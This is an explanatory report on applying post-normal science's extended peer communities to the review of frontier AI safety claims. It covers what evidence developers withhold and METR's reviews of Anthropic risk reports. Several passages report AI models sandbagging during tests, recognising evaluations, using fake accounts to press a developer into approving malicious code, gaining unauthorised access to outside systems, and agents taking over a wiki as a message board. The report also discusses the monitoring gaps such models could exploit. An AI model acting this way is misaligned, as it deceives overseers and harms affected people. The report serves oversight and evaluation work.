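# Who should review claims about frontier AI, and what they need to see

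## What an extended peer community is and why frontier AI raises the question

An extended peer community is a group of people who together check the quality of the scientific evidence behind a public decision. It includes credentialed specialists as well as people with a stake in the decision or practical knowledge of it. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed the idea in the early 1990s, mostly with environmental hazards in mind, and its best-known statement is in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993). Several writers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. It is especially relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that build those models also produce much of the evidence about how dangerous they are and keep a good deal of it private. Checking these companies' claims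 therefore requires deciding who should review them and what the reviewers need to see.

### What ordinary peer review relies on

In the familiar form of peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who judge whether the methods can support the conclusions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) traces this practice to the journal tradition that began with *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, which Henry Oldenburg founded in 1665. Reviewers see a report of the work and hardly ever the work itself, so they have to be specialists. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's account, only people trained in the subject can "read between the lines" of a research report.

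Referees who see so little can still do useful work because there is a second check. In principle, any competent practitioner should be able to repeat the experiment elsewhere. Machine learning conferences have tried to strengthen this check by asking authors for code and data, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits such norms with some of the field's credibility. Navaie also coded ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping a system's objectives compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true rate could be as high as about 28 per cent, so the result suggests that such checks are uncommon but does not show that they never happen.

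The second check is even weaker for a frontier model. A rival laboratory would need the data, the methods and an enormous amount of computing power to train the same model again and see whether it behaves as its maker reported.

### Post-normal science

Funtowicz and Ravetz thought ordinary peer review suited some problems and not others. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had used "normal science" to mean routine puzzle-solving within a research community's shared assumptions. Funtowicz and Ravetz used "post-normal" for policy problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". One of their examples was sea-level rise caused by climate change. Every link in the causal chain from emissions to flooding is uncertain. Much of the built environment may be at risk, and since cities take decades to rebuild, waiting for all the facts would be imprudent. In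 a short 2021 guide, Funtowicz added the COVID-19 pandemic as another example.

They drew the argument as a diagram with two axes. The first, systems uncertainty, measures how far a problem involves managing something inherently complex rather than finding a particular fact. The second, decision stakes, includes the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. When both are low, the problem belongs to applied science. At medium levels, it calls for professional judgment like that of a surgeon or senior engineer. When either is high, the problem is post-normal.

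Funtowicz and Ravetz base their case for lay reviewers on how the set of legitimate reviewers grows as a problem moves outward on this diagram. In pure research, reviewers assess how a result was produced, which only specialists can do. When people outside the field want to use the result, they can judge the product without following the research. A professional's clients can reasonably assess the professional too. For example, a patient with no medical training can ask for a second opinion without casting doubt on the first doctor's competence. In post-normal problems the purposes themselves conflict, so the reviewers come to include everyone with a stake. On this view, including lay reviewers extends what already happens whenever science is used outside the laboratory. Funtowicz and Ravetz also stated explicitly that lay review does not displace technical expertise in its accepted sphere.

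These reviewers assess quality, which in this sense differs from truth. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of measurements of a toxic substance, averaged over time or over a population. The average may be correct and adequate for general regulation, yet hide brief peaks that do damage, or harm to a susceptible group. A specialist who certified the arithmetic would then have certified something true but unfit for its intended use. Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche write in *The Ethos of Post-Normal Science* (2017) that normal science aims at knowledge and equates quality with certainty, while post-normal science aims at quality, understood as robust information fit for a decision. Funtowicz still described quality in terms of fitness for purpose in a 2025 conference talk, according to a summary by ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency.

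This shift gives people without scientific training something they can check. A resident near a factory who can't recompute an average exposure may still know what time of day the fumes are worst.

### The two extensions, and "extended facts"

The community extends in two ways. In what Kønig and colleagues call the internal extension, several disciplines assess the evidence together, so that no single field narrows the problem to fit its own methods. The external extension brings in representatives of all the relevant stakeholders, who help frame the problem, choose what to measure and check the results. Involving them early matters because reviewers who join only when the report is finished are badly placed to catch what Kønig and colleagues call a Type III error, a sound assessment of the wrong problem.

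Lay members also bring their own evidence, which Funtowicz and Ravetz called "extended facts". They included anecdotes, informal surveys and official information published unofficially. Kønig and colleagues list leaked documents, local experience and investigative journalists' findings. Such evidence has sometimes been decisive. Local citizens were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms that doctors later attributed to a previously unknown tick-borne illness, Lyme disease. After the Chernobyl accident, sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, knew their own acid upland moors, where radioactive fallout stayed available to plants far longer than on the lowland meadows where officials had got their figures.

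In AIDS research, patients, carers and activists made a different sort of contribution by scrutinising which problems researchers chose and how they judged treatments. Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledged that this made it harder to run blinded trials in which some patients receive no treatment, but thought patients should be in the discussion anyway. They also conceded that lay participants may lack theoretical knowledge and favour their own interests, but replied that experts have biases too. This dispute returns whenever someone has to choose the members of a review.

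### How far frontier AI meets the four conditions

Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, suggested that AI is a post-normal problem in 2018, before the current generation of models, in Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. In the full text, reprinted by Gulf Times, Kuziemski cited a comparison of 19 studies whose forecasts of future job losses ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models in 2023 that regulators could "mandate an extended peer community". Both are brief arguments by analogy, and neither settles whether the four conditions hold for any particular claim.

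For example, before a developer releases a new frontier model, it has to conclude, at least internally, that the model is safe enough for public use.

The facts behind that conclusion are uncertain, partly because it is, as Navaie points out, a claim about absence. The developer has to show that certain behaviour will not occur, even when someone tries to provoke it. Designers of commercial aircraft work to a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable history of failures, and no settled list of ways to fail, from which to calculate such a figure. Frontier systems are also general-purpose (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*), so testers cannot try every use. And a model may behave differently under test. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier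 AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an entry on this point, headed "Felt Unease". If models can sandbag (hide abilities during a test), then "any evaluation may be inadequate", and someone will still have to decide.

Values are in dispute because no test can decide what counts as "safe enough". Two reviewers could agree on the probability of an accident and disagree about whether to accept it. Funtowicz and Ravetz observed that a rare accident may matter less to a manufacturer than to its customers, especially where liability laws are lax. They also noted that much depends on whether a society presumes a process is safe until someone proves it dangerous, or dangerous until someone proves it safe. AI also raises the question of which harms to count. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* includes discrimination, lost privacy and lost jobs among the harms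 it lists, and a test for catastrophic misuse would measure none of these.

Almost everyone agrees that the stakes are high, though people differ enormously over how high. Navaie is concerned with irreversible, civilisation-scale harm, and argues that a 99.9 per cent success rate means little if the remaining 0.1 per cent could contain a catastrophe. As in the toxic-substance example, a correct average hides the cases that matter.

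Urgency is the condition that fits frontier AI least well, because a company largely chooses its own release date. Companies do face real pressure from competition. According to Navaie, a laboratory bears a first-mover disadvantage if it submits to hostile replication while its rivals do not. The urgency may also be real for a government facing a model already in wide use. But in a review before release, the company making the claim sets much of the timetable, so reviewers have grounds to ask for more time that they would not have in a flood. The lack of urgency does not take the claim out of the post-normal zone, since high uncertainty or high stakes would be enough to put it there.

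Many claims about frontier AI fall outside that zone. For example, specialists can check a model's score on a published mathematics test as an ordinary technical matter. The score becomes part of a post-normal problem when someone offers it as a reason to trust the model with a consequential decision.

Navaie's code of eight principles for AI safety research goes furthest in turning the idea into procedure. Navaie presents it as a form of post-normal science that invites "extended peers" to take part through public audits, community critique and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The extension is fairly narrow. When researchers want to withhold material as too dangerous to publish, the decision goes to a committee with at least three members: the principal investigator, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. Users and affected communities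 have no guaranteed seat. They can object afterwards through a public channel, but without having seen the withheld material.

### Where the evidence sits

The main difference between frontier AI and the cases that gave rise to the idea of an extended peer community is who holds the evidence. The Cumbrian farmers could observe the moor directly, and the people who noticed Lyme disease saw its symptoms around them. These outsiders had evidence that the experts lacked, so the remedy was to include them in the discussion. With a frontier model, the company whose claim is under review holds much of the decisive evidence, including what went into training, which internal tests the model failed, and how earlier versions behaved. Members of the public see the released product and their own conversations with it.

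Funtowicz and Ravetz noted that the results of applied research are often "corporate know-how", owned by the business or agency that paid for them. When such results bear on policy, they wrote, the argument spreads from science to confidentiality and the citizen's right to know, and the peer community grows to include investigative journalists, lawyers and pressure groups. Private ownership of results was a complication in their account, but it is close to normal in frontier AI. Amodio thinks the companies' preference for proprietary knowledge undermines the widening of expertise on which post-normal science depends, and Navaie describes the most capable systems as being behind "confidentiality walls".

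Outsiders can have evidence about a model's effects in daily life that the company lacks, much as the farmers did. Once a model is in use, for example, a nurse may notice that it gives bad advice about a particular kind of patient, and the developer may have no record of the mistake. But outsiders will usually have very little evidence about what an unreleased model could do if misused. Decisions about who reviews a claim and what they can see therefore have to be made together. A broad panel that sees only the published report can question its framing and omissions, but can't tell whether the tests happened as described. Deep access would let a small technical team check the tests, though the team may never ask whether they were the right ones.

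### The possible reviewers and the basic terms

In this report, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models. A reviewer is anyone who helps check a claim about an AI system, with or without technical training. An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines the developer's practices.

What an evaluator can learn about a model depends on its access. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and the developer may release a different checkpoint from the one that was tested. Black-box access lets a reviewer only send the model inputs and see its outputs, roughly as an ordinary user can. White-box access lets a reviewer examine or change the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which indicate how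 small changes to those numbers would alter the result). Outside-the-box information covers how the developer made the model and how people use it, including training data, internal test results and deployment records.

Five groups could supply reviewers beyond the usual machine learning specialists. Domain scientists, such as virologists or psychologists, know the field that a claim touches, and they are the internal extension in Kønig and colleagues' sense. Workers see what happens when an AI system is introduced into their job, and users see how it responds to what people actually ask of it. Civil society groups, including consumer and civil rights organisations, can gather many such experiences and speak for people who have no direct dealings with a developer. Insiders are a developer's current or former employees or contractors who know things that are not public. They fit the environmental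 model least well, since they are often specialists themselves, but their knowledge is the nearest equivalent in frontier AI to the farmers' knowledge of the moor. Unlike the farmers, they may not be free to share what they know.

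## Stating the claim and finding out what evidence is withheld

Anyone choosing among these groups, or deciding what to show them, needs to know exactly what the developer is claiming. A statement like "our model is safe" is hard to review because people can argue about it while thinking of different dangers. The first step is therefore to split it into parts that could each be false independently. For each part, the reviewers write down what evidence would settle it and who has that evidence.

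Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests that policymakers ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what shows that the test supports the claim. One of its examples is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People may conclude that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, but such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which the Olympiad problems don't test. The conclusion may still be true, but it would need other evidence.

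Suppose a developer says that nobody can use its model to build a biological weapon. Whether that is true depends on how much the model would help without safeguards, how often its filter stops a determined person, whether the filter runs on all the traffic it should, and whether a thief could copy the model and run it unfiltered. A virologist could judge how much the unfiltered model would help. Checking that the filter runs everywhere it should requires deployment records, which the developer has, but no knowledge of biology.

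Reviewers often have to split a claim into parts themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Splitting a claim shows which part lacks a method, though it can't supply one.

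### Four kinds of claim

A claim that a model can do something is the easiest kind to check, because an evaluator only has to get the model to do it. A claim that a model *cannot* do something needs much more support, since an evaluator who fails may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), an evaluator, found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about use of the model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. In its summary, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a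 negative one, a mistake that someone reading only the summary probably couldn't have noticed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that the model lacked key abilities and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release.

Claims about how a model tends to behave are harder to check because the model may act differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that studies deception by AI systems, calls this "evaluation awareness" and warns that it could make a deceptive model look harmless.

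Reviewers can then agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason could be better training, or the newer models could have recognised the test. More tests of the same kind would not show which, but a model's reasoning record, the text it produces while working towards an answer, might. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading these records.

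Reviewers need to know whether a safeguard works and whether it is turned on. Anthropic uses filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outsiders could have attacked the public version of the filter for months without discovering this gap, which became known because Anthropic disclosed it.

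Claims about effects on people need evidence collected after release. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes immediate effects, such as an inaccurate or stereotyped answer, from longer-term ones, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the economy. Capability tests can measure the accuracy of an answer, but they miss most of the effects that follow. If a developer says that its model helps pupils learn, reviewers need to know how well the pupils later did when working without the model, and a school may know more about that than the developer.

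### A worked example: METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in which it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (their pursuit of unintended aims) was low as of July. Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in February. It raised its estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

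Unusually, the developer, Anthropic, had already split the claim into eight parts. One, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Three are about behaviour. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It also expects little harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Two parts are about safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely to mitigate catastrophic harm in most of these cases but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is pervasively misaligned. The other two are that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, and that there is little risk from someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

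Some of these parts have parts of their own, and how they combine needs checking too. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking undiscovered pervasive misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25, but if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, the figure stays at one in five. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

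Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also supplied other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that October review, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change before publication.

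Anthropic acknowledged publicly that its monitoring of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gaps, but it described specific weaknesses only in the internal version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Examples in the withheld material led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would have concluded.

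METR's best guess was nevertheless that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR did not base its agreement on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An argument from limited capability gets weaker with every stronger model, whereas good safeguards might have carried over to the next one.

METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and it called Anthropic's case "far from adequate" for doing so confidently. It was also not confident that the methods behind the case would detect a higher risk. If a method would probably return "low" whether or not the risk was low, reviewers learn very little from that result. METR's own agreement is also fairly weak evidence, because it is an informed judgment about a document that the developer wrote, and METR ran no new tests for it.

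METR had much deeper access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A reader who looked only at the headline rating would have missed that disagreement.

### What developers usually withhold

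The table lists the main kinds of information that developers withhold and what outsiders cannot check without each. The last row covers effects on people, because the other rows provide little information about them.

| Withheld information | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|
| Training data | Capability: whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Training methods | Behaviour: whether good results reflect a real change or practice at the tests |
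| Computing power used in training | Capability: how big a step the model is, and how soon an old assessment will be out of date |
| Unreleased models | Any claim about a developer's models as a whole |
| Full reasoning records | Behaviour: whether the model recognised a test or held back |
| Internal test results | Capability and safeguards: whether the developer reported its failures along with its successes |
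| Incident logs | Safeguards and behaviour: how often things go wrong in practice |
| Records of customers' use | Effects on people: who relies on the model, for what, and with what result |

Claims about a model's behaviour are hard to assess without knowing how it was trained. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Someone who knew what went into the training could make a reasonable guess, but to anyone else, a better score could reflect either better behaviour or practice on similar tests.

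Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a developer keeps its computing power secret, outsiders don't know how much larger the next model is, so they can't tell whether an assessment of the current one still applies.

Unreleased models have become a serious gap because developers use them. The August report covered one called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying the model was "heavily used" by its own staff for tasks including writing software and generating training data. The public could not test Model 2 and knew it existed because Anthropic chose to mention it.

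Outsiders can't tell how much incident-log evidence they are missing. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. By Moody's account, OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

A developer may not know everything in its own logs, and preparing for an outside review can reveal what it missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million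 transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the latest edition of the main attempt to measure how much developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a type of information that a company could make public. One indicator in the 2023 edition, for example, was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. The index applies to each company's flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

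*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the ten developers scored in October 2023 averaged 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in the edition before 2025's, according to *Stanford AI Index 2026*, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM came first in the 2025 edition, and xAI and Midjourney came last.

Part of the drop from 58 to 40 probably reflects a real decline in openness, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, came last. A fair comparison would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

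A reviewer would still have much to check even if a company had a perfect score, because the index measures whether the company has published information, not whether the information is true or the model is safe. A company that admitted its safeguards often failed could outscore a rival that had excellent safeguards but published nothing about them. The total also doesn't show which items are missing. Two companies with 40 points each might have disclosed quite different things, and for a claim about safeguards, a missing incident log matters far more than a missing wage rate. Because the index scores flagship models, it reveals little about a system like Model 2 that a company uses only internally. It also counts only public disclosure, so a company earns no points for showing an evaluator material that it withholds from everyone else.

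### Which reasons for secrecy also apply to reviewers

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. Most of those reasons apply much less to vetted reviewers, meaning people who have passed a background check by the developer or a trusted body and agreed to keep what they learn confidential.

A developer can keep trade secrets from its rivals and still show the evidence to an outside reviewer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a detailed account of what made research faster would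 help a rival speed up too. But METR is not a rival, and Anthropic did show it the material. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had similarly given METR access to internal models with their raw reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A reviewer might still join a competitor later. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest managing that risk by vetting reviewers, limiting what they can take away and requiring a cooling-off period.

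Redacting evidence makes a review harder for the public to check, even when the reasons for redacting it are good. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both Anthropic and METR were significantly uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its account of the facts.

The risk of theft applies even to vetted reviewers. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every additional copy is another thing to steal. Attackers also target evaluators. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes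 they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send a model's weights to an evaluator's office, but a poor reason to refuse an examination on the developer's own machines.

A company can justifiably withhold details from the public for as long as publishing them would be dangerous. Examples include step-by-step results from a biological weapons test and weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, since a future model might learn from those weaknesses how to evade it. Yet someone outside the company has to see this material, because whether the safeguards are adequate depends on it. Splitting the claim into parts reduces the number of reviewers who need the dangerous details. A virologist assessing what a model knows about pathogens needs them, but a reviewer assessing how the company responds to alarms does not.

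Customers' privacy is a reason to withhold records even from a trustworthy reviewer. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' plans, and they have not agreed to let a stranger read the conversation. Reviewers therefore have a weak claim to raw customer records, but they can often work with counts or anonymized samples. The developer's staff could also run an analysis that the reviewers specify. Privacy does not justify withholding records of internal tests, which seldom involve customers. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, for instance, included some from its own testers and training environments.

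Legal liability is the weakest reason for withholding evidence. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear a review will uncover improprieties that expose them to legal or reputational harm. If that fear justified withholding evidence, developers would withhold the most when the evidence was worst, and reviewers would see a flattering selection. Developers do have a legitimate worry that a court could force a reviewer to hand over confidential material. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle such demands, which seems proportionate.

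A developer can therefore seldom justify keeping evidence from every outsider, but it can often justify showing it to only a few. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which tracks how 13 organisations publicly document their models' impacts, warns that private disclosure alone cannot produce trust and accountability. Publishing a list of the evidence that reviewers used but could not share, as METR did in a table in its November assessment, is a partial remedy. A union or a patients' group could use the list to see which conclusions it was taking on trust, and ask why each item was withheld.

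## Deciding who should take part

Once it is clear what a developer is claiming and which evidence is missing, someone has to choose the reviewers. People who argue for a broad group usually mix three reasons. The epistemic reason for including someone is that they may know something that bears on the claim. The democratic reason is that they may have to live with the consequences if the claim is false. The practical reason is that their presence may make other people readier to trust the result.

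The same person often qualifies on all three grounds, so they are easy to confuse. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) separates the first two with a thought experiment about sheep farms in Cumbria. Suppose some London financiers had bought the farms just before the Chernobyl accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and bear the losses, but only the farmers would know how sheep behave on those hills. An organiser who invited everyone with something to lose would include the financiers but could miss the farmers, who understood the problem.

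Someone with a stake can take part by sending a solicitor or answering a survey, but someone included for their skill has to come in person because the discussion will raise questions that nobody foresaw.

Choosing participants on the practical ground would give yet another list. In a British poll from March 2001 that Collins and Evans cite, 89 per cent of people trusted doctors to tell the truth, compared with 65 per cent for scientists and 27 per cent for business leaders. Trust in scientists fell substantially when the question linked them to government or industry. An organiser who cared only about public confidence might therefore put a family doctor on a panel about computer security.

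Trust can still matter a good deal. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of citizens whether local universities should be allowed to do research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. It approved the research under conditions much like the existing national guidelines. The panel seems to have changed the rules very little, but participants widely considered the process a success.

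### Everyone with a stake, or everyone with relevant experience

Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed admitting everyone with a stake because they cared about the quality of the evidence, and they explicitly denied arguing from a general wish for more democracy. They thought that people who know a hazard at first hand do some of the work that a sceptical colleague does in ordinary peer review.

They therefore admit people who have a stake in the issue, but justify including them mostly by what they know. Stake and knowledge tend to go together in a local pollution dispute, but the example of the financiers shows that they don't have to. In *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, Ravetz (2006) later called the extended peer community an "essentially political idea" and thought its legitimacy still had to be established.

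Collins and Evans object that post-normal science gives no rule for who should take part. They accept that certified experts should not decide alone, since other people also know relevant things. That leaves the question of how far participation should extend, which they call the "problem of extension". If nothing separates experts from the public, an organiser has no reason to stop adding members.

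Collins and Evans argue that expertise comes from experience, whether or not the person has a certificate. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to the field. Someone with interactional expertise can hold a serious conversation with its members but couldn't do their work, like a sociologist who has spent years among physicists. Collins and Evans would reserve technical judgement for people with relevant expertise. Some people without degrees would qualify, but many with degrees would not, because a scientist working outside their own specialism counts as a member of the public. By that standard, a machine learning researcher has no special authority on whether a chatbot makes people lonelier.

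Stakeholders keep their rights in this scheme but exercise them in a separate, political part of the decision. Monetary policy works roughly this way, with a small group of specialists setting interest rates once the targets are in place. For a frontier model, the political part would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the technical part would be estimating the risk. Collins and Evans would run the two parts in parallel and give the political part priority at first, because decisions usually can't wait for scientists to agree.

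A problem with this division is deciding who writes the technical question. Wynne (2008), a sociologist, replied that Collins and Evans had misunderstood his work when they reinterpreted it, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise or about the public's own concerns and meanings. Supporters of genetically modified crops, for example, point to evidence that the crops do not harm health, but *Post-normal institutional identities* (Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli, 2017) describes an EU-funded study in which food safety was not prominent among citizens' concerns. People had questions that even a panel of excellent toxicologists would not have answered: why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators could stand up to large companies.

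Collins and Evans partly concede the point, acknowledging that specialists may receive questions that do not match the public's worries. Their boundary seems right for judging evidence once everyone has agreed on the question. It is much less convincing for choosing the question, where people with a stake should have a say even if they have no relevant expertise.

### Longino on shared assumptions

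In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption will have trouble noticing it. Criticism from people with different standpoints brings it to light, which is a reason to include them that doesn't depend on their having a stake or a particular skill. For this to work, a community needs recognised places for criticism, public standards that critics can appeal to, and a willingness to change its views in response. It also needs what Longino calls tempered equality of intellectual authority, which means that nobody's argument should count for more because of their wealth or rank, but the group may take account of real differences in knowledge. Members owe every serious critic an answer, though they need not give every opinion equal weight.

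According to Collins and Evans, in the British dispute over 2,4,5-T, a chemical that farm workers used, a scientific advisory committee found the chemical safe provided that people took suitable precautions. Farm workers answered that nobody could take those precautions in the conditions where they used it. The committee could have been right about the toxicology and still reached the wrong conclusion, because it had assumed working conditions that did not exist. A safety argument for an AI system could go wrong in the same way if it assumed that tired staff would read every alert.

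Shared assumptions are a plausible worry in AI safety, where many specialists know one another and have similar training. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn in *AI Safety for Everyone* that treating the subject as mainly about threats to human existence may exclude researchers who approach it differently. Of the 383 papers they reviewed, the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. A panel drawn from one circle of evaluators could easily meet Collins and Evans's standard of expertise but fail Longino's.

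Longino's argument sets no limit on whom to include either, since there is always another standpoint. Collins and Evans would include people for their distinctive experience as women or as members of an ethnic group where it is relevant, but they reject social position as a qualification in itself. They quote Arie Rip, who studies technology assessment, as saying that people have to earn participation through specific claims about the issue. An organiser could adapt this by asking which assumption a proposed member is likely to challenge. If nobody can name one, the case for adding that person is fairly weak.

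### The sheep farmers and the AIDS activists

Two cases have shaped much of this debate. In one, scientists ignored outsiders who could have helped them, and in the other, outsiders managed to take part.

After Chernobyl, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills, and in June 1986 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but they had relied on figures from the wrong kind of soil, and the ban became indefinite. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes what happened next, based on long interviews with the farmers.

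The farmers' most useful knowledge was about sheep. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer, but the farmers knew the lambs would strip the sparse grass there within days. Scientists also spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to see whether it would keep caesium out of the sheep, and fenced the animals into separate plots to compare results. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

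Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex nearby. Scientists insisted that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. Farmers who blamed Sellafield for everything were wrong, but they were right to doubt the scientists' certainty. They didn't know more physics than the scientists, but they remembered the secrecy after the 1957 fire and judged the new assurances by the old ones. Collins and Evans call this ability "discrimination", and people who have dealt with an AI company for years may have it too.

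Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questioned Wynne's view that the farmers and scientists were defending their social identities. Whether or not Wynne was right about that, the farmers were right about the fences. But this is only one case, and interviews with farmers are a poor way to find out how often local advice would have misled the scientists.

In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise but couldn't express it in a form that the scientists would accept. Only one side needs to learn the other's language, and here the scientists could have learned the farmers'. Failing that, the farmers needed a go-between, perhaps a scientist from an environmental group. Even a good go-between may struggle, because much practical knowledge is tacit: people acquire it by doing and can't fully put it into words. Meisch, Bremer and colleagues (2021), in *Extended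 Peer Communities*, identify four difficulties with using such knowledge: communicating, representing, appropriating and assessing it. One way to assess it is to ask for a prediction. The farmers could say what would happen to the fenced sheep, even though they couldn't have written a paper on sheep behaviour.

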